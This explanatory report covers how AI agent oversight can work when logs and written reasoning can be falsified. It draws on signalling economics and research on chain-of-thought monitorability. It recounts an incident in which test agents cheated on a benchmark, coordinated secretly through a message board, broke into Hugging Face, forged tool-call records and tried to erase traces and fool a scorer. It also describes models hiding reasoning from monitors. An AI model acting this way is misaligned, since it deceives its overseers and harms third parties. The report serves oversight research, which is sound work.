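# What oversight of AI can fall back on when logs and written reasoning can be falsified

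## How AI agents are overseen, and how a record can be false

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Agents write software, search the web, make purchases and run experiments, often with nobody watching. Overseeing them means finding out what they did and stopping them from doing what they should not. In practice, this mostly involves a monitor reading an agent's written record for signs of misconduct. The monitor may be a person but is more often another AI model. At the leading AI companies, monitors read the records of agents that do internal work, and human reviewers then judge whatever the monitors flag.

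Oversight relies heavily on reading an agent's logs and written reasoning because this takes little effort. It works only to the extent that those records are accurate, and the agent writes many of them.

### What an agent run leaves behind

In an invented example, a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test in the software that prints her company's invoices. A test is a short piece of code that runs a program on a known case and compares the result with the right answer. This test uses an invoice for three items at 3.333 euros each. The total should be 10.00, but the program gives 9.99 because it rounds each item to 3.33 before adding.

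The agent combines a language model, which produces text, with scaffolding, the ordinary software that gives the model its instructions and carries out the commands it writes. The model starts with a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models, trains its reasoning models to produce one before they respond to the user. Here, the model writes in a few lines that the rounding looks suspicious and that it should open the file. The agent then makes tool calls, each of which is one action taken through a tool and recorded with its result. It opens the invoice program, opens the test, changes a line, runs the test again and gets back "1 passed". Finally, it writes to the programmer, "The invoice test now passes."

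The transcript is the full record of this run, with the inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and outputs in order. The computer systems around the agent also keep logs of events, which the agent does not write as part of its answer. The operating system records which programs ran and when. The version-control server, which stores every saved state of the code, records which lines changed in each file.

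Now suppose the agent instead changed the test, replacing the right answer, 10.00, with 9.99, and left the rounding as it was. The test passes, but the customer's invoice is still a cent short. The closing message is word for word the same as after an honest repair, and only the tool calls and the version-control log differ.

| Record of the invoice run | What writes it | Who keeps it | Who reads it |
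|---|---|---|---|
| Closing message | The model | The programmer and the model's developer | The programmer |
| Chain of thought | The model | The model's developer | A monitor; the programmer may see little or none of it |
| Tool calls | The model writes the command, the scaffolding adds the result | Whoever runs the scaffolding | A monitor, and the programmer if she looks |
| Logs | The operating system and the version-control server | Whoever runs those machines | Engineers, mostly after something has gone wrong |

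The logged tool calls are easy to trust too much, because the scaffolding records whatever a command prints. If the agent has replaced the testing program with a two-line script that prints "1 passed", the scaffolding accurately records a false result.

Whether all this is kept depends on policy. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need after an agent causes harm: the prompts, any outside material the agent took in, its reasoning and actions, the records of each scaffolding component, and the timestamps and identifiers that link them. (The paper calls the whole collection an "activity log"; here, "log" has the narrower sense.) It recommends that developers store complete records by default for an initial period, which can be extended for an investigation. At the time, the AI company Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by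 default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers had agreements that Anthropic would store nothing unless the law required it.

People outside the companies see much less. Public databases of AI incidents draw on news stories and voluntary reports, which usually don't include the chain of thought. Some outsiders get fuller access by arrangement with the companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and information about how they monitored AI internally.

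### Four ways a record can mislead

A record can leave something out. "The invoice test now passes" is true, but it omits the one fact the programmer needed. Chains of thought can also omit things, and researchers test for this by adding something to the prompt that could sway the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, collects several such experiments. In one, Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter even when it was wrong, which cut accuracy by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. In a later experiment, the prompt contained a suggested answer. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged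 it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These models date from 2023 to 2025, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones, but the experiments show that fluent, detailed reasoning can omit what decided the answer.

Logs also have gaps for more ordinary reasons. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose stored snapshots may not show whether someone accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

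A model sometimes writes out reasons that did not produce its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem whose prompt contained the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that arrived at 4, with some invented arithmetic, but an analysis of its internal activity found that those steps had little effect on the result. In another of their examples, which involved no hint, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found a kind of lookup ("something near 36" plus "something near 60") running alongside features that calculate. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described ordinary schoolbook addition. To test whether a stated step contributed to an answer, Barez and colleagues suggest changing the step to its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant. In the invoice run, the agent might write that company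 policy is to round each item, so 9.99 must be correct. If it would have edited the test whatever the policy was, that sentence does not explain the edit.

A model may also word its reasoning to suit the expected reader. Developers train models partly by scoring their output and adjusting them towards whatever scores well. If the scoring penalises any talk of cheating in the chain of thought, a model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it, and the score does not distinguish the two. Ezell and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which strong pressure of this kind led models to hide the misbehaviour. OpenAI has since disclosed that it accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models. It found no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can tell from the available records what an AI system is doing, but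 it expects that enough such pressure would cause one.

Finally, someone or something can alter the record, either during recording, as the script that prints "1 passed" does, or later, by deleting lines from a log. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents at OpenAI had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. The falsified parts were in the records of tool calls, not in the chain of thought.

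Of these four, only deliberate alteration requires intent, and here intent need only mean that the agent takes a step because of what a reader will then believe. (Records can also be altered without intent to deceive, as when a file is cut off or staff black out private data before sharing a transcript.) A model can omit things, or state reasons that had no effect on its answer, simply because of how it computes answers. Training can produce reader-friendly wording with no plan behind it, although a model that had worked out who was reading and chosen its words accordingly might leave much the same text. So even if an overseer established that an agent had no wish to deceive, its records could still be false.

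### What a false record costs

How far overseers can rely on a record depends on how hard it would have been to produce a false one. A record is forgeable if the party under oversight can produce a false version with little more effort than a true one, however much effort either takes.

The closing message of the invoice run is the easiest kind of record to forge, because a false message is as easy to write as a true one. Faking the result of the test command takes a two-line script. Forging the version-control log would take a break-in if the log is on a server where the agent has no right to change anything, but only a single command if it is on a machine that the agent administers. How easily a record can be forged therefore depends as much on access as on the kind of record. It can also change overnight, because a forging method that took one agent hours to find takes the next one almost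 no effort to reuse.

At one end of this scale are messages that do not directly affect anyone's payoff and matter only through what the listener does next. Economists call them cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm that has to place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding job or an easy one without knowing her ability. If she would be bored in the easy job when able and overwhelmed by the demanding one when not, she has no reason to lie and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability, the firm learns nothing from what she says. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed the cases in between. Suppose the truth is a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and the sender wants the listener to believe a number higher than the truth by an amount b. The listener can't trust exact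 reports, because the sender would inflate them, but coarse reports can be credible, because the smallest available exaggeration may be so large that the sender prefers to tell the truth. With b at 0.1, the sender can credibly convey only whether the number is below or above 0.3. At exactly 0.3, the sender would like the listener to believe 0.4, and the two possible reports lead the listener to believe 0.15 or 0.65, which are equally far from 0.4. The cutoff is 1/2 − 2b, which follows from the equation that Wolitzky (2024) derives in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, so once b reaches 1/4 the sender can't credibly convey anything.

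An agent's account of its own work is cheap talk in this sense. The programmer can rely on it to the extent that the aims the agent acquired in training match hers, but oversight exists largely to find out whether they do. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts, and the same may be true of a well-trained model. But the overseer would need evidence other than the model's word to know that it was honest.

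A costly signal can carry information even when interests conflict. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account, in which employers can see applicants' education but not their productivity. In its example, one group of applicants is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. A quantity y of education costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain bar and 1 to everyone else. If the bar is 1.5, a less productive applicant who reaches it is left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse than earning 1 with no education, so that group stays below it. A more productive applicant who reaches it is left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than 1, so that group gets the education. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but it separates the groups because it costs less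 productive applicants more. If it cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

Most records can be falsified, but only with some effort or risk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this situation with a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. The penalty can represent the effort of falsifying a document or the risk that a random audit uncovers it. In the equilibria Kartik studies, nearly every sender exaggerates and the receiver discounts accordingly. The receiver can still identify senders with poor news, but those with the best news cluster on the highest messages, which makes them harder to tell apart. The model applies only loosely to AI agents, which may not calculate as its senders do, but it gives a reason to expect "everything passed" to be the least informative report an agent can make.

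It is tempting to conclude that a thorough, expensive check is a good one, but this confuses the cost to the checker with the cost to the forger. Imagine that the programmer spends a whole day on the transcript of the invoice run, and that the agent had replaced the testing program before the first line she reads. Her day costs the company a good deal and costs the forger nothing. Alternatively, she restores the original test from the version-control server and runs it on her own machine. That takes her a minute, and to get past it the agent needs code that really returns 10.00. (It could still cheat by writing a special case for that one invoice. A second invoice with different numbers, which the agent has never seen, takes her another minute and closes off that trick.)

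In Spence's example, a bar of 1.1 sorts applicants exactly as well as a bar of 1.9, but the higher bar requires more from the productive group. A rule that every agent must write a ten-page justification of its work would set a high bar but be useless, because an agent can write a false justification of that length as easily as a true one.

Checks that are hard to fake often take a lot of work, because to get evidence that the agent could not have shaped, someone usually has to ask another party, examine the model's internals or redo part of the agent's task. That effort is not what makes a check hard to fake, so a check that takes less work is better if it is equally hard to fake.

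In the invoice run, the programmer can disregard everything the agent wrote or could have rewritten and still have the server's list of changed lines and the program itself, which she can test on any invoice. An agent that spends days on a research question or on a company's network may not leave evidence that is as easy to check. What evidence can an overseer still rely on after setting aside the agent's own account?

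## An incident in which AI agents falsified parts of their transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, and hundreds of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside investigators study the agents' behaviour on its premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. In August, they tried to establish what the agents had done during one week of July from records that some of the agents had falsified.

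### How a test turned into a break-in

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified vulnerability. As proof, the agent submits a "flag", a piece of data that it should be able to get only by breaking in. Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment). OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another. About 95% of the agents involved in the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

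ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the benchmark's tasks are impossible because the specified vulnerability can't be used to break in. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. On July 8, one of them noticed that it could leave messages for the others on an internal server from which all the sandboxes fetched software. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

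Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, submitting it would have earned a perfect score. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag the wrong way. From the evening of July 9 until the attack, most of the activity on the board went into trying to fool this scorer, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

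The attack grew out of this work. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed online, and the next day agents got into the company's servers. About 700 agents eventually took part. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 mentioned getting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 mentioned finding task solutions or the records of other runs. Hugging Face locked out the last agents on July 13.

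### What the agents could and could not falsify

At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. This figure comes from an AI classifier that seems to have used a narrow definition. Looser counts, which included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, came to around 50%.

Far fewer agents actually falsified anything. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls. In one of them, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause. According to the transcript, the command printed "SPOOFTEST" and finished at once. All the falsified calls the investigators found were small tests like this one, and obvious to anyone who looked. They found no agent that had falsified a long series of calls in pursuit of a further goal.

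The agents' methods improved fast. On July 9, they could only add false text before a command's real output. By July 11, they could replace the output entirely, and soon afterwards they could make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least a dozen agents contributed to this research, and several seem to have crashed their own runs in the process. They then posted working tools on the message board, one with safety notes. By July 11, an agent could download a tool to forge the tool-call record, which had been hard to forge three days earlier. Nearly a hundred agents reproduced the results.

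| Record | What the agents had managed by July 13, as far as the investigators saw |
|---|---|
| Later tool calls in the transcript | Falsified in at least 96 transcripts |
| Earlier entries in the transcript | Many attempts to change or erase them, none successful |
| Log files inside the agent's own sandbox | Edited and deleted, with no effect on the transcript |
| Entries on the message board | Some attempts to edit or delete them, none successful |
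| Chain of thought | No attempts to falsify it |

The agents failed to change earlier entries in their transcripts. This mattered to them because many had already seen a calculated flag and expected the scorer to find that moment and disqualify them. They could reach some log files in their own sandboxes, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts by a different mechanism. The agents usually worked this out, but some deleted the files anyway in case it helped.

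The agents also tried to force their sandboxes to reset, which would have wiped recent activity from the transcript. The investigators have weaker evidence about these attempts, because a successful reset would have erased some of the signs that an agent caused it. They think it unlikely that any agent succeeded, mainly because the message board contains a long history of failed attempts.

Even the best falsification method required setup actions that were visible in the transcript, so a careful reader could find the point after which the tool calls were no longer reliable. The method also didn't let an agent read anything that the transcript did not show. A tamper-evident log, which reveals changes to existing entries, would not have caught these falsifications, because the agents changed the results before the system recorded them.

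The agent was candid in its chain of thought throughout. When the command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST", the agent wrote there that the spoof had worked. This accurate explanation is a few lines from the false tool result in the same transcript.

In the cases the investigators saw, agents that wrote about manipulating transcripts wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. They also often wrote about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about deceiving humans. One of the clearest exceptions was an agent that submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as a temporary diagnostic. The intended target is relevant to what these models are disposed to do, but it matters less to whether an overseer can use the record, since a false tool result misleads a human reader just as well as a scorer.

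### How OpenAI found out

The attack began on systems run by OpenAI, but Hugging Face noticed it first. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, its monitoring had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. The company could tell that the attacker was an autonomous system of AI agents but did not know which model powered it. The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

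On July 19, an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate its own systems. OpenAI then learned that it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

Falsified tool calls do not seem to explain the delay. OpenAI acknowledges that it had earlier signals. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the internal server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The July tests also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products, which it believes would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Accurate records existed, but nobody both read and understood them in time.

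### Checking the sources against one another

The investigators' main source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with complete chains of thought. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted them, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had. But the transcripts couldn't show whether others were missing, so the investigators needed a record created separately to check.

The investigators could check the transcripts against OpenAI's copy of the message board, which contained about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. If the transcripts were complete, each message should have appeared in its author's transcript. On their second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack, and could trace only three of the 15 to an author. OpenAI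 repeated the check on about 300 messages and traced 25%. Most of the attack was missing from the transcripts the investigators had been reading.

OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators already had some of them. This time, an AI agent working for the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the tool call that wrote them. It linked six more to a particular agent or to a script that an agent had left running, and it could not identify the source of the last one. If agents missing from the dataset had written 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would contain one or none of theirs only about 4% of the time. This assumes that the AI agent's matches were right. Many transcripts still had gaps, partly because of sandbox resets, so the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents'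 activity on the board.

Tracing a message also confirms that one tool call had the effect shown in the transcript, but it can't confirm a tool call that left nothing on the board.

The investigators in turn used the transcripts to check the message board. They searched for agents trying to delete or edit messages and found some attempts but no successes. By July 19, however, agents had gained administrator access to the cluster of machines that ran the board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until July 20. The investigators had no transcripts from those last days, so they could not rule out that agents had altered the board before OpenAI copied it.

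The names on the messages were also unreliable, because any agent could post under any name. On July 13, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action it had not intended. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and 429 messages carried signatures. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators could usually see from the transcripts which agent had written a message, whatever name it carried.

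The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. To put events in order, the investigators found points where an agent had seen the time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times one by one and predicting each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, but estimates could be hours off where clock readings were sparse. The readings were also tool results, the kind of record that agents had learned to falsify, so an outside check was useful. OpenAI looked up the correct times for 20 actions, and the estimates for those were accurate to within a few minutes.

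To learn what the data could not show, the investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The researchers explained how the company had assembled each dataset and said that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. OpenAI later published dated examples, starting with an agent that left a note asking for a missing file on May 12. Other statements were harder to check, because the investigators could not question the research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they worked on terms agreed with the company. The staff's statements about the datasets were most valuable as evidence where the investigators could test them by tracing messages.

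Hugging Face had evidence from outside OpenAI. The agents had taken over a third party's rented machine and used it as a base for the attack. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that machine. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack from these logs. According to its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the recovered logs record about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13.

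The agents had full control of the rented machine, so they could have altered those logs. What makes the reconstruction more convincing is that Hugging Face compared the logs with records from its own servers. An agent that wanted to falsify both would have had to make them agree. (That was perhaps not out of the question, since the agents also gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure.)

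Hugging Face reports that the attack ended on July 13, when it cut off access, and the transcripts show agents losing access that day. But Wijk and colleagues relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the break-in. Comparing the transcripts line by line with Hugging Face's server records would be a stronger test, because a command that an agent had hidden could still have left a trace on the servers it reached.

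Motive is hard to infer from server records. Hugging Face inferred from them that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. The investigators, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The two aims overlapped, and the investigators found them hard to separate in some cases. But many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and nobody could have learned that from the servers alone.

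Another group, Swarm traces, later studied the incident using only public information. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September 2026, reports many previously unknown behaviours, including attempts by agents to remove traces of their work. So although the agents apparently failed to erase anything from OpenAI's transcripts, an investigator can't assume that the traces the agents left elsewhere are complete.

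### What the investigators may have missed

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long, far more than three people could read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. OpenAI provided the API credits for this, which came to roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting them process up to 400 million tokens a minute.

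The AI agents that did this reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have. They did catch many ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to side with the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, its summary of the case of the malicious code disguised as a diagnostic did not make clear that the agent had been malicious or deceptive. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them.

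The investigators nearly missed the falsified tool calls. They had originally planned a single two-day visit. On their second visit, they searched all the transcripts they had for deception, but the search did not detect the falsified calls. They found some only on the third visit, while following up an earlier search, and then searched specifically for tampering. That search found the 96 transcripts but missed several cases they already knew about, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. They think it missed these mostly because the falsification was complicated and often happened in background processes that were hard for the classifier to follow.

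The true number is therefore probably higher than 96. It is hard to say by how much, because a handful of known misses is not enough to estimate the search's detection rate (the chance that it finds misconduct that occurred).

A more worrying possibility is that some agents falsified their transcripts so well that nothing looked wrong. The investigators can't exclude this, but they doubt it. The tests they saw fell far short of falsification that leaves no evidence, and they would expect agents to have produced some intermediate cases first. They found none. They also saw no messages on the board announcing such a success, although they did not search the board thoroughly for them.

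The argument is reasonable, but the classifier that overlooked simple tests might also overlook intermediate cases. These agents wrote openly about their experiments in their chain of thought, so an agent that used the method in earnest would probably have written about that too, and a search would have had a fair chance of finding it. If the agents had also disguised their reasoning, the absence of intermediate cases would be much weaker evidence.

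The investigators are not sure why the agents left their reasoning unaltered. A scorer with the full transcript could have read it, and one agent wondered about this, writing "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" One possible explanation is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their chains of thought, so the models may never have learned to treat it as something a scorer reads. The agents may also have picked up the idea that scorers don't read it from the ExploitGym paper or from general knowledge of how such scorers work. If the training explains it, the most useful evidence in the investigation existed because of how OpenAI chose to train its models, and a developer that chose differently might not have it.

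## The case for keeping written reasoning readable

In the July incident, the chain of thought was the only record that none of the agents seems to have tried to falsify. Many AI researchers think developers should protect this record before they look for substitutes. They accept that written reasoning is incomplete, but argue that a model can't do hard tasks without it, that nothing else a monitor can read gives as much information for as little effort, and that no replacement is ready.

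### Why hard tasks force a model to write

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) sets out the argument. It has about forty authors, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere.

Nearly all leading models are Transformers, neural networks that produce text one token at a time. For each token, information passes through a fixed stack of layers, and a later layer can't send anything back to an earlier one. To return an intermediate result to the first layer, the model has to write it as a token and read it back in, so the chain of thought is its working memory.

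As a simplified example, take a model with 100 layers that needs 10 of them for each step of a problem. It can do 10 steps in a row in one pass through its layers. A problem with 40 steps, each depending on the one before, needs four passes, so the model has to write down at least three intermediate results. If training teaches it to do each step in 5 layers, two passes are enough and it has to write down only one intermediate result.

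The argument also requires that people can understand what the model writes. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, but Korbak and colleagues expect it by default, because models learn from huge amounts of human text and tend to keep using words in their ordinary sense.

If both premises hold, an agent that writes a misleading chain of thought to hide something makes its own performance worse. An agent planning an elaborate sabotage needs working memory for the plan, so it becomes worse at carrying the plan out if it keeps the plan out of the text.

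Readable reasoning protects only against actions that the model needs to work through in writing. In the invoice run, changing 10.00 to 9.99 in the test takes hardly any thought, so the agent could reason at length about rounding and write nothing about the edit. Korbak and colleagues concede that even on a hard task the text may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. They also leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. They think harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's systems, probably do. They think this is less likely for a quick, damaging action by an agent that people already trust with something important.

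Models also write out reasoning when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before cheating. One reason may be that developers who reward only the final answer put little pressure on the reasoning to look good, whereas the closing message is always under that pressure. But a model could lose this habit. Nobody knows how much of monitoring's past success depended on the habit and how much on models needing to write out their reasoning.

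Korbak and colleagues warned that ordinary development decisions could make a model's written reasoning unreadable. Training that rewards only correct answers does not reward legibility, so the reasoning might drift away from readable English as developers scale up this training. Developers might also score the reasoning itself, for instance to make it shorter, and even rewarding attractive final answers could affect the reasoning, since much of the same network writes both. Some new architectures let a model reason at length in internal numerical states without writing any text.

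### Measuring what a monitor can tell

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed a way to track whether this was happening. They test whether a monitor can predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether it is cheating. The result depends on the monitor as well as the agent. For example, an accurate chain of thought in French doesn't help a monitor that can't read French. The monitor only has to get the right answer from the text, which doesn't need to match the model's internal computation.

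Their score multiplies the share of runs with the property that the monitor flags by the share of runs without it that the monitor leaves alone. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. The more familiar F1 score combines the share of misconduct caught with the share of flags that are correct, so it changes with how often the agent misbehaves. For a monitor that judges 99% of bad runs and 99% of good runs correctly, F1 is 0.99 if half the runs are bad but about 0.66 if one in a hundred is. The product of the two rates is 0.98 in both cases, which makes it better for comparing models, but it doesn't show that half the flags people must review in the second case are false alarms.

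To calculate the score, researchers need to know what the agent really did. Guan and colleagues arranged this in several ways:

- They changed something in the prompt, measured whether the model's behaviour shifted, and asked whether the monitor could detect the influence. In one test, they told the model that it would not be deployed if it turned out to have advanced cybersecurity knowledge.
- They set problems with very few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem, and asked whether the monitor could find the route the model took.
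- They set tasks whose outcome gives the agent away. If a coding task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the agent must have subverted the tests.

Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that read only the actions and final answers, and monitors that read everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and monitors generally did badly when they had only actions or a short chain of thought to read. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, did not make models materially harder to monitor at the scale OpenAI had then reached. A developer could make monitoring easier by running a smaller model for longer, which gave similar capability and more readable reasoning but used more computing power.

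METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) also found that letting monitors see GPT-5's reasoning raised their detection rate by over 50 percentage points. The benefit was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but this result is hard to interpret because METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, and the monitors caught Claude very often even without them.

These measurements come from 2025 models. They are good evidence that written reasoning was then the best readily available source of information for a monitor, but the case for preserving it depends on how newer models behave.

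### How far a model can choose what it writes

A long chain of thought can still mislead a monitor if the model can control what goes into it. Researchers call this ability controllability, and overseers want it to be low. OpenAI measures it with over 13,000 tasks, each pairing an ordinary benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords, or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

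OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported encouraging results in March 2026. When 13 models were instructed to control how they wrote their reasoning, their scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning. In one open model, it fell more than tenfold during training. Because AI companies were scaling up reinforcement learning, it seemed that models might find it harder to hide their reasoning.

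OpenAI did not understand why control was so low or know whether it would stay low, and it described the test as an early warning. The tasks, such as writing in lowercase, are also only a stand-in for hiding a plan.

The warning came within six months, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on September 3. When chains of thought ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, the older GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in only 1.7% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, but Astra did so in 60.9%. The card also includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation.

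| Measurement in the system card | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens that followed the instruction (OpenAI's test) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Reasoning that followed the instruction (AISI's test) | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of mathematics problems solved half the time without written steps, in human working time (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Score of a monitor that reads only the reasoning | Higher at most lengths | Lower at most lengths |
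| Score of a monitor that reads only the actions | Lower | Higher |
| Score of a monitor that reads everything | Higher at most lengths | Lower at most lengths |

In one of OpenAI's examples, models had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything except the question. Astra filled its reasoning with descriptions of a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly. GPT-5.5 Thinking and Sol went back and forth about the instruction and then discussed the question anyway. Recalling a name takes no working memory, so this example doesn't show that Astra can solve a problem with several steps without writing them down. In another example, Astra worked through a physics problem that did take several steps. It wrote them in alternating capitals, which people can still read.

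Most of the drop in monitorability came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of which are empty or nearly so. They often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. When Astra writes at length, the gap mostly closes, though not in every test. In the impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more often wrote plainly that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not regard Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment, but it affects a monitor in much the same way as concealment would.

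OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave and avoid notice. Astra considerably more often evaded monitors that read only its reasoning than Sol did. In one test, OpenAI merely told Astra that such a monitor was present, and Astra wrote much less.

The cause is still uncertain. In Astra, unlike in earlier models, control over its text increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that changes to the architecture don't explain the difference. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that Astra is a looped Transformer, which sends information through some of its layers more than once. In the simplified example above, a second pass through the 100 layers would double the number of steps the model could take before writing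 anything. So overseers would want to know how much looping a developer uses, even if it had nothing to do with Astra's control over its text.

Some of the people who argued about Astra had written the 2025 warning together. Safety researchers pointed out that the model reasons less in visible text, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, noted that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the warning, which asked developers to report such changes. OpenAI reported them in detail. But Korbak and colleagues had also asked developers to consider monitorability when deciding what to train and release, for instance by going back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. They allowed that a developer might reasonably trade a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in alignment (how well the model's aims match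 what its developer intends). OpenAI justified the release on similar grounds, although it described the loss as substantial. Three days later, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing".

### How much a model can do without writing

The argument from necessity weakens as models get better at working without written steps. To measure this ability, researchers make a model answer problems immediately, find the hardest ones it solves about half the time, and work out how long a person would need to solve them.

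*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2, 2026) reports AISI's results from testing new models before release. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Astra solved problems that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes. No model AISI had previously tested got beyond about 6 minutes. The earlier estimate in Astra's system card was 30.9 minutes, and AISI cautioned at the time that this might be too high if Astra's training data included some of the problems.

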